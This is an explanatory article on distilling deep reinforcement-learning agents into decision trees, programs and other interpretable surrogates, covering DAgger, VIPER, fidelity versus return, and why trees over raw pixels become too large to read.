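# Limits of distilling reinforcement-learning agents into interpretable models when the inputs are high-dimensional

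## What does it mean to explain an agent with an interpretable model?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. In most modern systems the agent's decision rule is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with hundreds of thousands or more adjustable numbers. Nobody can predict what the agent will do next by reading those numbers, which makes it a black-box agent. One can either copy its behaviour into a model that people can read, such as a decision tree or a short program, or train a readable model in the first place. Both approaches work well when a few meaningful numbers describe the agent's situation, but they run into trouble when the agent acts on images, for several reasons that are easy to mistake for one.

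### States, actions and returns

At each step of a task the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then supplies a number, the reward, and the next state. The rule that leads from states to actions is the agent's policy, written $\pi$. The agent learns to maximise its return, which is the total reward it collects, often with later rewards counted for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from step $t$ onwards as

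$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor no greater than 1. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An agent with good estimates of the best achievable Q-values can simply take the action with the highest one.

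Cart-pole is a standard small example. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it from falling. *MoËT* (2019), a paper on tree-based policies, gives the usual rules. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 successful steps. The agent earns one point per step, so a perfect undiscounted return is 200. If the pole is tipping to the right, a push to the right brings the cart back under it and has a high Q-value, while a push to the left may end the episode within a few steps.

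Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is also simple to play, but the agent of Mnih and colleagues received it as video. The console produces frames of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, 60 times a second. The researchers turned each frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the network the last four such frames together. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. One frame holds 84 × 84 = 7,056 numbers, so four hold 28,224. This is the state dimension, the count of numbers that describe the situation at one step, and it is 7,056 times that of cart-pole. Even this input leaves out much of the video, because the agent uses only one in every three or four frames, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The network is small by present standards, but its published layer sizes imply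 roughly 680,000 adjustable weights.

The inputs differ in what each variable means, as well as in how many variables there are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) separates tabular data, in which every variable means something by itself, from raw data such as images, in which a single pixel is of no use alone. "Pole angle" belongs to the first kind, and the brightness of one pixel in the third of four frames belongs to the second. Pong's high dimension comes from describing the game in pixels, since *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) described the same game with a handful of numbers for the position and motion of the ball and the player's paddle.

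### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree policy chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. The reader starts at the top node, called the root, checks its test against the current state, follows the branch for the answer, and repeats until reaching a leaf, which holds an action. In an invented tree for cart-pole, the root tests whether the pole leans right by more than one degree. On the "yes" branch, the next node tests whether the pole is swinging back to the left at more than ten degrees per second. If it isn't, the branch leads to a leaf with the action "push right". The path shows that the agent pushed right because the pole leaned right and was not recovering quickly, and that the cart's position did not affect the choice.

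Real trees for this task can be even smaller. Bastani and colleagues obtained a perfect return of 200 from a tree with one test and two leaves, on a version of cart-pole in which the cart also had to move to the right.

A reader can follow a decision tree step by step even when its variables mean nothing. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, used a network to compress each Atari input into 16 latent features, which are numbers with no meaning assigned in advance, and fitted trees to them. In one of their examples, from the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, the tree branches left because feature 12 (8,493.874) is below 14,173.283, branches left again because feature 4 (530.9578) is below 2,304.729, and selects action 7 because feature 2 (5,753.206) is below 6,694.608. The reader can't learn from these steps why the agent moved.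 Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, treats meaningful variables as part of a separate requirement called decomposability, under which each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation, and anonymous features don't meet it.

### Two distinctions

Surveys of the field usually sort methods partly by when the explanation arises. A policy is intrinsically interpretable if its form makes it readable, as with a small tree. An explanation is post-hoc if someone produces it afterwards for an agent that remains opaque. Distillation trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce a trained agent's decisions or action values. It counts as post-hoc, even though the surrogate may look exactly like a tree that somebody trained directly. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that "the explanation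 is still the approximated model, not the original policy".

Rudin and colleagues argue that explanations of black boxes are often incorrect or incomplete, and that designers should look for an interpretable model first. One of their examples is COMPAS, a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica worked with an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself. The inference was faulty because a variable can be important in an approximation without being important in the original. Rudin and colleagues call COMPAS's actual dependence on race unclear. Someone could make the same mistake with a decision tree that imitates a Pong agent, by assuming that the agent relies on the same variables as the tree.

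Explanations also differ in scope. They can be global, covering the agent's behaviour as a whole, or local, covering why it chose one action in one state. A tree can provide both. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) explains a single cart-pole tree globally with a map of its regions, plotted by pole angle and angular velocity, and locally by tracing the path through the tree at each moment of play. The map is possible because cart-pole has so few variables that fixing the cart's position and velocity at zero leaves only two to plot. An input of 28,224 pixel values has far too many variables to map this way.

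### Fidelity, return and simulatability

A surrogate can succeed or fail in three separate ways. Fidelity is how closely it matches the original agent. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, who distilled the controllers of simulated drone teams into trees, use the common definition:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{\pi}(x) = \pi(x)\right]$$

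Fidelity is the share of states $x$ in a test set $D$ for which the tree $\hat{\pi}$ and the network $\pi$ choose the same action. Their trees reached 97.9%. The choice of $D$ matters a good deal. Researchers normally collect the states from the trained agent's own play, as *ReShap* (2026) does by recording every state the agent visits, so that the surrogate reflects behaviour that actually occurs. But Milani and colleagues warn that a model fitted in this way may fail in novel situations, and a fidelity score from familiar states does not measure how well it performs there.

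Return is the score the surrogate collects when it plays the task itself, and it does not always rise with fidelity. At 97.9% agreement, a cart-pole surrogate would depart from the original about four times in 200 steps, and its return would depend on which four. Bastani and colleagues constructed a corridor task to make the mismatch between fidelity and return as large as possible. The agent starts in the middle. The best policy walks left and, just before the end, turns off to collect a reward of, say, 30. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best one everywhere along the best route except at the turn, but collects nothing. A policy that always goes right has far lower fidelity, because it disagrees at every step until the far end, but it collects more than 29 there.

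Which of the two measures matters depends on what the surrogate is for. If the tree will replace the network, its return matters, and disagreement with the network may be harmless. If the network stays in use and the tree is meant to explain it, a high return is little evidence that the explanation is accurate, because the tree may achieve that return with a different policy.

Lipton calls a model transparent in the sense of simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. For trees, he distinguishes the size of the whole model from the length of a path from root to leaf, because the total number of nodes can grow much faster than the path length. The drone trees, at a depth of 15, have about 1,800 internal nodes per drone. Following one decision takes at most 15 comparisons, which is tedious but feasible,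 while grasping the whole controller means holding all of the roughly 1,800 comparisons in mind.

A tree is not always readable. Lipton argues that sufficiently deep trees, like unwieldy rule lists and very large linear models, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a cart-pole network with four inputs, two hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, so a person could compute its output with a calculator. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same standard to the large trees produced by VIPER, the distillation method of Bastani and colleagues. It counts them as explainable, since one can always list the tests that led to an action, but not as interpretable, since people cannot do the computation themselves.

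Researchers can test simulatability directly. Qian and Zhao gave people the surrogate and a set of game states and asked them to work out the surrogate's action by hand. They also asked participants to watch clips and rate their trust in each agent on a five-point scale. Trust ratings don't measure simulatability, since people may well trust an agent whose rule they could never apply.

### What a readable policy is for

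Milani and colleagues say that one obstacle to using agents in the real world is that their behavior is hard to verify and predict. Decision trees help with verification because each leaf assigns a single action to a region of states with simple boundaries, which standard solvers can handle. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to prove, in 1.5 seconds, that their cart-pole tree keeps the pole within its limits for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics.

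In their experiment with a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in trials. But the solver showed that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The researchers located the region in which the tree took a bad action, added one test at the top to override it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. It is hard to imagine repairing 680,000 weights so simply. However, the original network did not have this failure, and a solver's results for a surrogate have to be checked separately before they can be applied to the original. Farooq and Iqbal did this by simulation. Their trees satisfied 16 of 18 properties, with a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%, and the original networks' results were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. This is good statistical evidence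 that the results carry over, but not a proof.

Sometimes inspecting the model is enough. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a decision tree learned for the cart-pole task and point out that its policy treats left and right differently, though the task is symmetrical. This need not be an error, since many asymmetrical policies balance the pole well. But an engineer would want to know about the asymmetry, and two hundred perfect scores would not have revealed it.

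The natural test of prediction is whether people can tell what the agent will do. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) built the user study in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* around this task, and noted that such studies were rare in the field.

### Distilling, training directly, or showing examples

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a newer review with the same main title as Milani and colleagues' review, covers more than 250 papers up to 2024. It sorts them by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Interpretable policies are the largest group among the explanations of whole policies, with 88 works. Of these, 34 distil a trained agent into a surrogate, and half of the 34 use decision trees. The other 54 learn a policy whose form is readable, though that count somewhat overstates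 the work on this approach, because 20 of them are hierarchical policies, which break a task into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 were meant to be interpretable.

The two surveys classify tree policies differently. Milani and colleagues treat them as explanations of single actions. Saulières treats them as explanations of whole policies, arguing that the readable policy is the main product and the reason for any one action follows from it. Both classifications are right, and much of the appeal of trees is that they explain single actions as well as whole policies.

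A third option is to leave the network as it is and show people how it behaves. A policy summary does this with a small set of selected states or clips, and 21 of the works in Saulières's survey produce one. Luss and colleagues observe that some global methods, including trees, can also explain individual instances, but that selected trajectories cannot. Other tools explain single actions, chiefly saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most affect a choice, and counterfactual states, which show a slightly altered situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Clips still have one practical advantage over trees, because a rally in Pong is equally easy to watch whether the agent's input was a handful of numbers or 28,224.

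## How is a trained agent distilled into a decision tree?

The simplest way to distil an agent is to run it for many episodes, record each state and the action it takes there, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the state. This method, called behaviour cloning, turns the problem into ordinary classification. Farooq and Iqbal built their decision trees for drones from 100,000 state-action pairs, gathered over 1,000 episodes, with 50 numbers describing each state.

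Most of this work grows the tree with CART, an algorithm from 1984. CART starts with all the recorded states in one group. It tries yes-or-no tests on every variable, keeps the test that leaves the actions in the two resulting groups least mixed, and then repeats the search within each group. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of states in the group with action $k$. A group that is half "push left" and half "push right" scores 0.5, and a group with only one action scores 0. CART never revises an earlier test, so a smaller tree may fit the same data.

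### Why an accurate copy can drift off course

Behaviour cloning can fail because the surrogate's actions determine which states it encounters next. Suppose a cart-pole tree makes one mistake and the pole leans further than it ever did under the original agent. No recorded state resembles this one, so the tree's next action is little better than a guess, and the state that follows may be even less like the recorded ones.

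Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the surrogate's error rate on the states that the original agent visits, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, and $J$ the expected total cost of a policy, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

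where $\pi^*$ is the original and $\hat{\pi}$ the surrogate. The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, and the surrogate may then do badly for all the steps that remain. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the surrogate would make 0.2 mistakes per episode if it stayed on the agent's route, yet the bound allows an extra cost of 40. This is not just a loose estimate, since there are tasks in which the cost really does grow with the square of $T$.

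Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they fitted a steering rule to a human player's laps. Training on more laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and showed little about how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The copy often got stuck against an obstacle and stayed there because its training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

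### DAgger: labelling the states that the copy visits

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing states by running the surrogate itself:

1. Run the original agent, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action that the original agent would take in each of those states.
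4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new surrogate to the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

The surrogate's actions only advance the game, and the original agent supplies all the labels. Labeling states in step 3 is laborious for a person, but a trained network can label any number of them, so DAgger is well suited to distillation. With DAgger, the kart in the game Super Tux Kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 states each.

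DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with a quantity $u$:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is, roughly, the error rate of the best available surrogate on the states collected over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the original agent takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from handing control of an episode from the original to the surrogate one step at a time. Each of the $T$ handovers matters only if the two disagree at that step, and a disagreement loses at most $u$. If the original can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the total reward lost grows in proportion to $T$. But in cart-pole, a single bad push at the wrong moment can forfeit all the remaining reward, so $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

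DAgger can work with high-dimensional states. In the Mario experiment, 27,152 yes-or-no features described the situation, and the surrogate, a set of four linear classifiers, still played far better than the behaviour-cloning copy. DAgger reduces drift, which is a problem of copying in general, but it does not make the surrogate readable, and nobody could follow this one by reading its weights.

### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

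DAgger treats a disagreement in a harmless state just like a disagreement in a dangerous one. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, uses the agent's Q-values to tell them apart. It gives each state the weight

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return from following the original agent from state $s$, and the second term is the return if the agent first takes the worst possible action and then carries on as usual. When the pole is upright and still, a push either way is easy to correct, so the weight is close to zero. When the pole is about to pass the point of no return, the weight is nearly the whole of the remaining reward.

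VIPER adds one step to DAgger. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new sample from the accumulated data, selecting states with probability proportional to their weights. The sample contains many more copies of the critical states, so the unmodified CART algorithm concentrates the tree's tests on them.

VIPER's weighting requires Q-values, which many agents do not supply. When an agent outputs only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues replace each Q-value with the logarithm of the action's probability. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which distils agents into logical rules and uses VIPER as a comparison, takes the gap between the agent's two highest action scores. These substitutes measure how strongly the agent prefers an action, which is not quite the same as how much the return depends on that choice. For example, an agent might score its two best actions almost equally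 in a state where a third would be disastrous. The gap would then be small, although VIPER's weight would be large.

The bound for the weighted method is

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T\epsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

with high probability after enough rounds. In words, the surrogate's total cost exceeds the original's by at most $T$ times its training loss, plus a term that grows very slowly. The factor $u$ has not vanished altogether, because $\epsilon_N$ is now a weighted loss and the stakes enter through the weights. The improvement is that each mistake counts according to the state in which it happens, whereas DAgger's bound charges every mistake at the worst-case price. A surrogate that is accurate in the critical states therefore gets a much better guarantee.

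The proof applies to Q-DAgger, a version of the method whose loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no misleading local minima). The loss for decision trees is not convex, so the proof does not strictly cover them. Bastani and colleagues present the tree version as a heuristic, so the evidence for VIPER comes from its experiments.

### The corridor, with numbers

The corridor task from the previous section shows how counting disagreements differs from measuring lost return. With nine squares on each side of the start and a limit of 30 steps, the turn-off near the left end is worth 30 and the right end is worth 29.5. A policy that always goes left and one that always goes right each make ten moves before the episode ends.

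The left-going policy differs from the best policy on one move out of ten, when it walks past the turn-off, and that move reduces the return by 30. The right-going policy differs on nine moves out of ten, but the first eight lose nothing, because the best policy could still take over, walk back and collect the 30 in time. The ninth yields 29.5 instead of 30, a loss of 0.5. Counting disagreements therefore ranks the left-going policy higher, even though it loses 30 and the right-going policy loses only 0.5.

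The comparison above uses the return lost by the action the policy actually takes, but by the paper's definitions, VIPER's weight uses the worst action available in principle. The corridor has a third action, "down", which ends the episode with no reward everywhere except at the turn-off. If the minimum includes it, every state where either policy errs has a weight of 30. The weighted errors are then 30 for the left-going policy and 270 for the right-going one, so the worse policy again scores better. Leaving impossible actions out of the minimum restores the correct ranking. The weight is an upper limit on the return a mistake can lose, and in some tasks it is well above the actual loss.

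### What VIPER achieved, and on which inputs

On Atari Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds with ten sampled episodes in each and produced a 769-node tree with a perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459, so VIPER used about six times as many nodes to gain the last point. The 31-node tree for toy Pong took five numbers as input: the ball's position and velocity along two axes, and the paddle's position.

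On cart-pole, where a three-node tree had been enough for a perfect return, Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that a controller brings the cart and pole back to rest, which is stricter than keeping the pole up. Neither their neural network nor the tree distilled from it met this requirement. They therefore distilled a controller computed from the known physics, instead of a reinforcement-learning agent, into another three-node tree. Each of its leaves holds a linear formula that turns the four state variables into a force. Using a close approximation of the physics, they proved that this tree brings the system back to rest from any start in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero.

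In the Pong experiment, the original agent was a deep Q-network that played from images, but the tree received only the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. The paper calls this a seven-dimensional state, although it lists eight quantities. Each training example paired these numbers with the action the network chose from the corresponding frames. Somebody had to decide which quantities mattered and find a way to extract them from the screen, and the tree does not include that step.

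In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues defend giving the tree ready-made variables as a reasonable limitation for safety-critical systems, and add that most verification tasks need a model of the system's dynamics in terms of such variables anyway. This is a good argument if the aim is to deploy a tree with provable properties, but a weaker one if the aim is to explain the network, which had to work from four frames of pixels with no ready-made variable for the ball's velocity. Even the verification argument applies only partly to Pong, because the researchers had no model of the game's dynamics and could check only how far a state can change before the tree's action changes.

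### Linear leaves, slanted boundaries and regions

Several later methods keep the basic procedure but change the form of the surrogate. An ordinary tree for choosing actions gives the same action for every input that reaches a given leaf. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, instead fitted a linear function in each leaf to the agent's Q-values, with a separate tree for each action. The surrogate takes the action with the highest predicted value. They tested it on Mountain Car (two input numbers), where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill, on cart-pole (four input numbers) and, in a first attempt at raw pixels, on the game Flappy Bird. The cart-pole trees had about 416 leaves and averaged a return of 148, compared with 176 for the network.

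A tree can match the network's Q-values more closely and still earn a lower return. On Mountain Car, M5, an older method of growing trees with linear leaves, matched the Q-values with an average error of 0.18, against 0.47 for the U-trees. But it scored −179 when it played, against −155 for the U-trees and −126 for the network. Both methods learned from a record of the network's whole training period, including its early mistakes. M5 gave the whole record equal weight, while the U-trees fitted the later, more competent play more closely.

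A standard tree tests one variable at a time, so it can draw only horizontal and vertical boundaries. *MoËT* (mixture of expert trees) avoids this limitation by dividing the states with a weighted sum of the variables and assigning a small tree to each part. In a grid world with exits on both sides, for example, the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER approximates the diagonal with a staircase, which takes 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid. MoËT needs 3 nodes for a grid of any size.

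Besides Pong, the tests covered tasks with two to eight state variables. On cart-pole, the best mixture reduced to a single inequality on a weighted sum of all four variables and agreed with the network in over 99% of states. VIPER's best tree had a depth of six and agreed in 97% of states. The inequality is shorter but may not be easier to understand, because a reader has to weigh four variables together instead of checking them one at a time.

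In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide the state space into regions instead of building a tree. They choose a set of points, assign every state to the nearest point, and fit one linear function to each resulting region. The method starts with a single region. After each round of fitting, it selects states that are far from their region's central point and for which the critic, the part of the original agent that estimates Q-values, predicts a low return for the distilled model's action. It clusters these states and places a new point at the centre of each cluster.

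On Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task with eight state variables, this took about 56 regions, while placing new points at random took 152 and did slightly better. On the harder Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 24 variables, about 117 regions gave a return of 226, compared with 313 for the network, and 364 randomly placed regions did worse still. One possible weakness is that a low predicted return doesn't always mean a bad action, since a robot that is already toppling is likely to get a low return whatever it does. VIPER removes most of this effect by subtracting the worst Q-value from the state's value, but Deproost and colleagues rank states by predicted return alone.

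The Bipedal Walker surrogate is also hard to read. The robot has four motors, so each region needs four formulas. Each formula has 24 weights and a constant, which makes 100 numbers per region and about 11,700 across all 117 regions. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between regions may also be too complex to give much insight.

### Programs

A surrogate can also be a short program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a network that drives a simulated racing car using 29 sensor readings. They first wrote a template, or sketch, that limits the search to programs that switch between standard feedback controllers, which correct an error based on its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. The method then tries program structures, tunes their constants to match the network's actions,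 and keeps improving the best program as long as its reward rises.

The resulting acceleration program uses only two of the 29 sensors. It targets an engine-speed reading of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. This is about as readable as a policy gets, although much of the readability comes from the sketch. Without the sketch, a twelve-hour search found no program that could finish a lap. The search also failed when the researchers left out states from the program's own driving, which is the drift problem again in a different kind of surrogate.

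The programs took longer per lap than the network, 1:02 against 0:54 on one track and 2:39 against 1:50 on another. But they completed four tracks that they had not trained on, and the network crashed on all four. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with a reward that encouraged caution. Of the 13 networks that learned the first track, 76% completed one of the new tracks paired with it and 69% completed the other. All four that learned the second track completed both of its new tracks. So at least part of the programs' advantage came from slower driving rather than from their simplicity. Verma and colleagues note that they tested only symbolic inputs, and name perceptual inputs as the next step.

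### Pruning a finished tree

Another option is to distil a large tree first and prune it afterwards. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts from trees with at most 1,024 leaves, on tasks with two to 17 state variables. Its main method runs the tree, counts how often play passes through each node, removes the least-visited nodes and measures the return again. If the return has fallen too far, the method restores the nodes whose removal caused the drop. This check is necessary because a rarely visited node may prevent a crash, the same concern that led to VIPER's weights.

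On cart-pole, pruning reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32 leaves. The rise may be partly due to chance, since returns varied between episodes with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 165.

Pruning by return can also make the tree less faithful to the agent, since the pruning test does not measure fidelity. Even before pruning, one of Ringer and Tokic's trees scored 233 on the ordinary version of Lunar Lander, while the network it imitated scored 149. The higher score is welcome if the tree will replace the network, but it also suggests that the tree may not explain the network's behaviour accurately. *SPOT* (2025) goes further and argues for optimising a tree's return directly, without a teacher.

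### Tree size and state dimension

The table sets out how large some of these surrogates were and how much of the original's return they kept.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Surrogate | Size | Return (surrogate / original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, continuous | 2 | Deproost and colleagues | about 6 regions | 90.8 / 93.7 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 / 200 |
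| Lunar Lander, continuous | 8 | Deproost and colleagues | about 56 regions | 154.8 / 161.8 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 17 | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 / 4,189 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | Ringer and Tokic | at most 1,024 leaves | 5,023 / 8,898 |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 17 | Ringer and Tokic | at most 1,024 leaves | 1,815 / 3,917 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | Deproost and colleagues | about 117 regions | 226.0 / 313.0 |

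The two half-cheetah trees imitate different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a tree needs thousands of nodes to perform about as well as a good running policy, even though all 17 variables have a clear physical meaning. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, with 50 variables, more than doubled in size, to about 4,200 internal nodes, when the permitted depth rose from 15 to 20. Counting how often each variable is tested can at least summarise a tree of that size. For example, 18% of the tests use the distance to the nearest target, and 9% use the distance to the boundary.

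A tree's size depends on more than the number of input variables. In the *MoËT* experiments, VIPER's trees stopped improving at a depth of 8 on cart-pole, which has four variables, but only at a depth of 12 on Mountain Car, which has two. The shape of the boundary between actions also matters, because a slanted or curved boundary takes many tests to approximate even with only two variables.

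## Why does a tree over raw pixels grow too large to read?

Two numbers can record a ball's position, but an image spreads that information over thousands of pixels, and no single pixel contains it. An ordinary decision tree tests one pixel at a time, so it needs many tests to find the position. A simplified version of Pong shows how many tests this takes.

### One lit pixel

Suppose an image of 84 by 84 pixels is black except for one lit pixel, the ball, which may be anywhere. The policy moves left if the ball is in the left half and right otherwise. If the tree receives the ball's column number, it needs only one test (is the column 42 or lower?) and two leaves.

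Each test in a tree over pixels can only check whether a particular pixel is lit. A "yes" locates the ball, since there is only one, but a "no" rules out just one of 7,056 positions. The path on which every answer is "no" ends in a leaf with one action, which must be correct for every position not yet ruled out. Because the two halves of the screen need different actions, this path must rule out every pixel in one half, which takes 84 × 42 = 3,528 tests. A tree of yes-or-no tests always has one more leaf than it has tests, so the smallest possible tree has 3,529 leaves.

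No other order of tests improves on this. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere, the smallest tree takes about 2,646 tests per decision on average. When the ball is on the right, the explanation for the move is a list of 3,528 dark pixels.

Such a tree also needs a lot of data. Suppose the training images show the ball in only half of the left-hand positions. Training adds no tests for pixels that were never lit, so a ball in any of the other 1,764 positions reaches the last leaf and the policy moves the wrong way. With the column number as input, a few examples near the middle would place the boundary almost exactly.

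Real games are easier than this example in one respect, because objects can cover more than one pixel. If the ball covered two by two pixels, each test could rule out four positions, so the tree would need roughly a quarter as many tests. Testing a single pixel can be enough to detect a large obstacle. But real games also have several moving objects. If the right move depends on both the ball and the paddle, the tree has to locate one and then repeat the search for the other on each branch.

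The tree can be kept small if a test is allowed to use all the pixels at once. Such a test could give every pixel in the left half a weight of 1 and every pixel in the right half a weight of −1, multiply each pixel's brightness by its weight, and add up the results. The sum is positive if the ball is on the left and negative if it is on the right. The tree is back to one test and two leaves, but the test now contains 7,056 weights. They would be unreadable as a list but are obvious as a picture, white on the left and black on the right, though only because this task has such a simple answer. Checking a decision by hand is also easy here, since all but one of the products are zero. In a real frame most pixels are not black, and the same check would take thousands of multiplications.

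A single weighted sum also can't test some simple conditions, such as whether a ball is above a paddle when both can appear anywhere. Suppose the sum should be high when the ball is above the paddle and low when it is below. With the paddle in the middle, moving the ball from bottom to top must raise the sum, so pixels at the top need larger weights than pixels at the bottom. With the ball in the middle, moving the paddle from top to bottom must raise the sum, so pixels at the bottom need the larger weights. Each pixel has only one weight, whichever object covers it, so the weights can't meet both requirements. This problem doesn't arise in Pong because each paddle stays in its own column, where the weights can have the opposite sign.

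### Too many tests, and tests without meaning

The pixel tree is far too big, and a test on one pixel means very little to a reader. Either problem can occur without the other. Qian and Zhao's trees for Atari games used only 16 inputs, but nobody had assigned those inputs a meaning. The half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues tested physical quantities that an engineer would recognise, but it had 9,757 nodes. Ringer and Tokic point out that people may find a larger tree with clear variables more readable than a smaller one.

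Even fairly small trees can be hard to understand in full. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a tree for a harder version of cart-pole, in which the cart must first swing the pole up. The training procedure allowed up to 32 leaves, and the final tree had 29 nodes. According to the paper, this may already be too large to interpret completely, although a reader can still study parts of it and notice, for example, that two branches mirror each other. A tree with hundreds of leaves is far too large to interpret completely, even when every variable has a name.

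A lit pixel in the toy example shows where the ball is, but in a real game a bright pixel at the same place might belong to the ball, an obstacle or the scenery. Earlier tests on the path may determine which it is, but then the reader has to interpret each test in light of all those before it.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018, when they fitted their linear model U-trees directly to the pixels of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes. The input was four consecutive images, each 80 by 80 pixels according to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). To explain a decision, they highlighted the pixels along the tree's path with above-average influence on its predictions, which they called super-pixels. Most of the tests fell on the most recent image, often on the pipes and the bird, while the other three images added information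 about the bird's location and speed. The highlights show where the tree tests the images, but not what it tests for there or how the tests combine.

### Replacing pixels with objects

Three years later, some of the same researchers tried to make the tree smaller and its tests meaningful. *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called RAMi, short for Represent And Mimic. The researchers tested it on Flappy Bird and two Atari shooting games, Space Invaders and Assault. For each game they trained an agent and collected 50,000 samples of play, using 80% to fit the trees, 10% to tune them and 10% to test them. Each image contained 49,152 numbers (128 × 128 pixels in three channels).

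The trees predicted an action's advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, rather than predicting actions directly. The advantage is the difference between the return expected after the action and the return the agent normally expects from the state. Each tree takes the action as one of its inputs, and each leaf holds one predicted advantage.

The researchers compared three descriptions of the image. The first was the raw pixels. The second came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of latent features and rebuild the image from them. The third came from their own network, IMONet, which uses masks to divide the image into three regions and describes each with 16 numbers. In Flappy Bird, the masks roughly separated the background, the pipes and the bird, and the tree received 48 numbers per image instead of 49,152 pixel values.

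They also tried a new learner in place of CART. Monte Carlo regression tree search tries out many sequences of tests and scores each resulting tree as a whole, much as a chess program looks several moves ahead before choosing one. The score is

$$-\log\left(\sum_i \frac{N_i}{N}\,\sigma_i^2\right) - \lambda L$$

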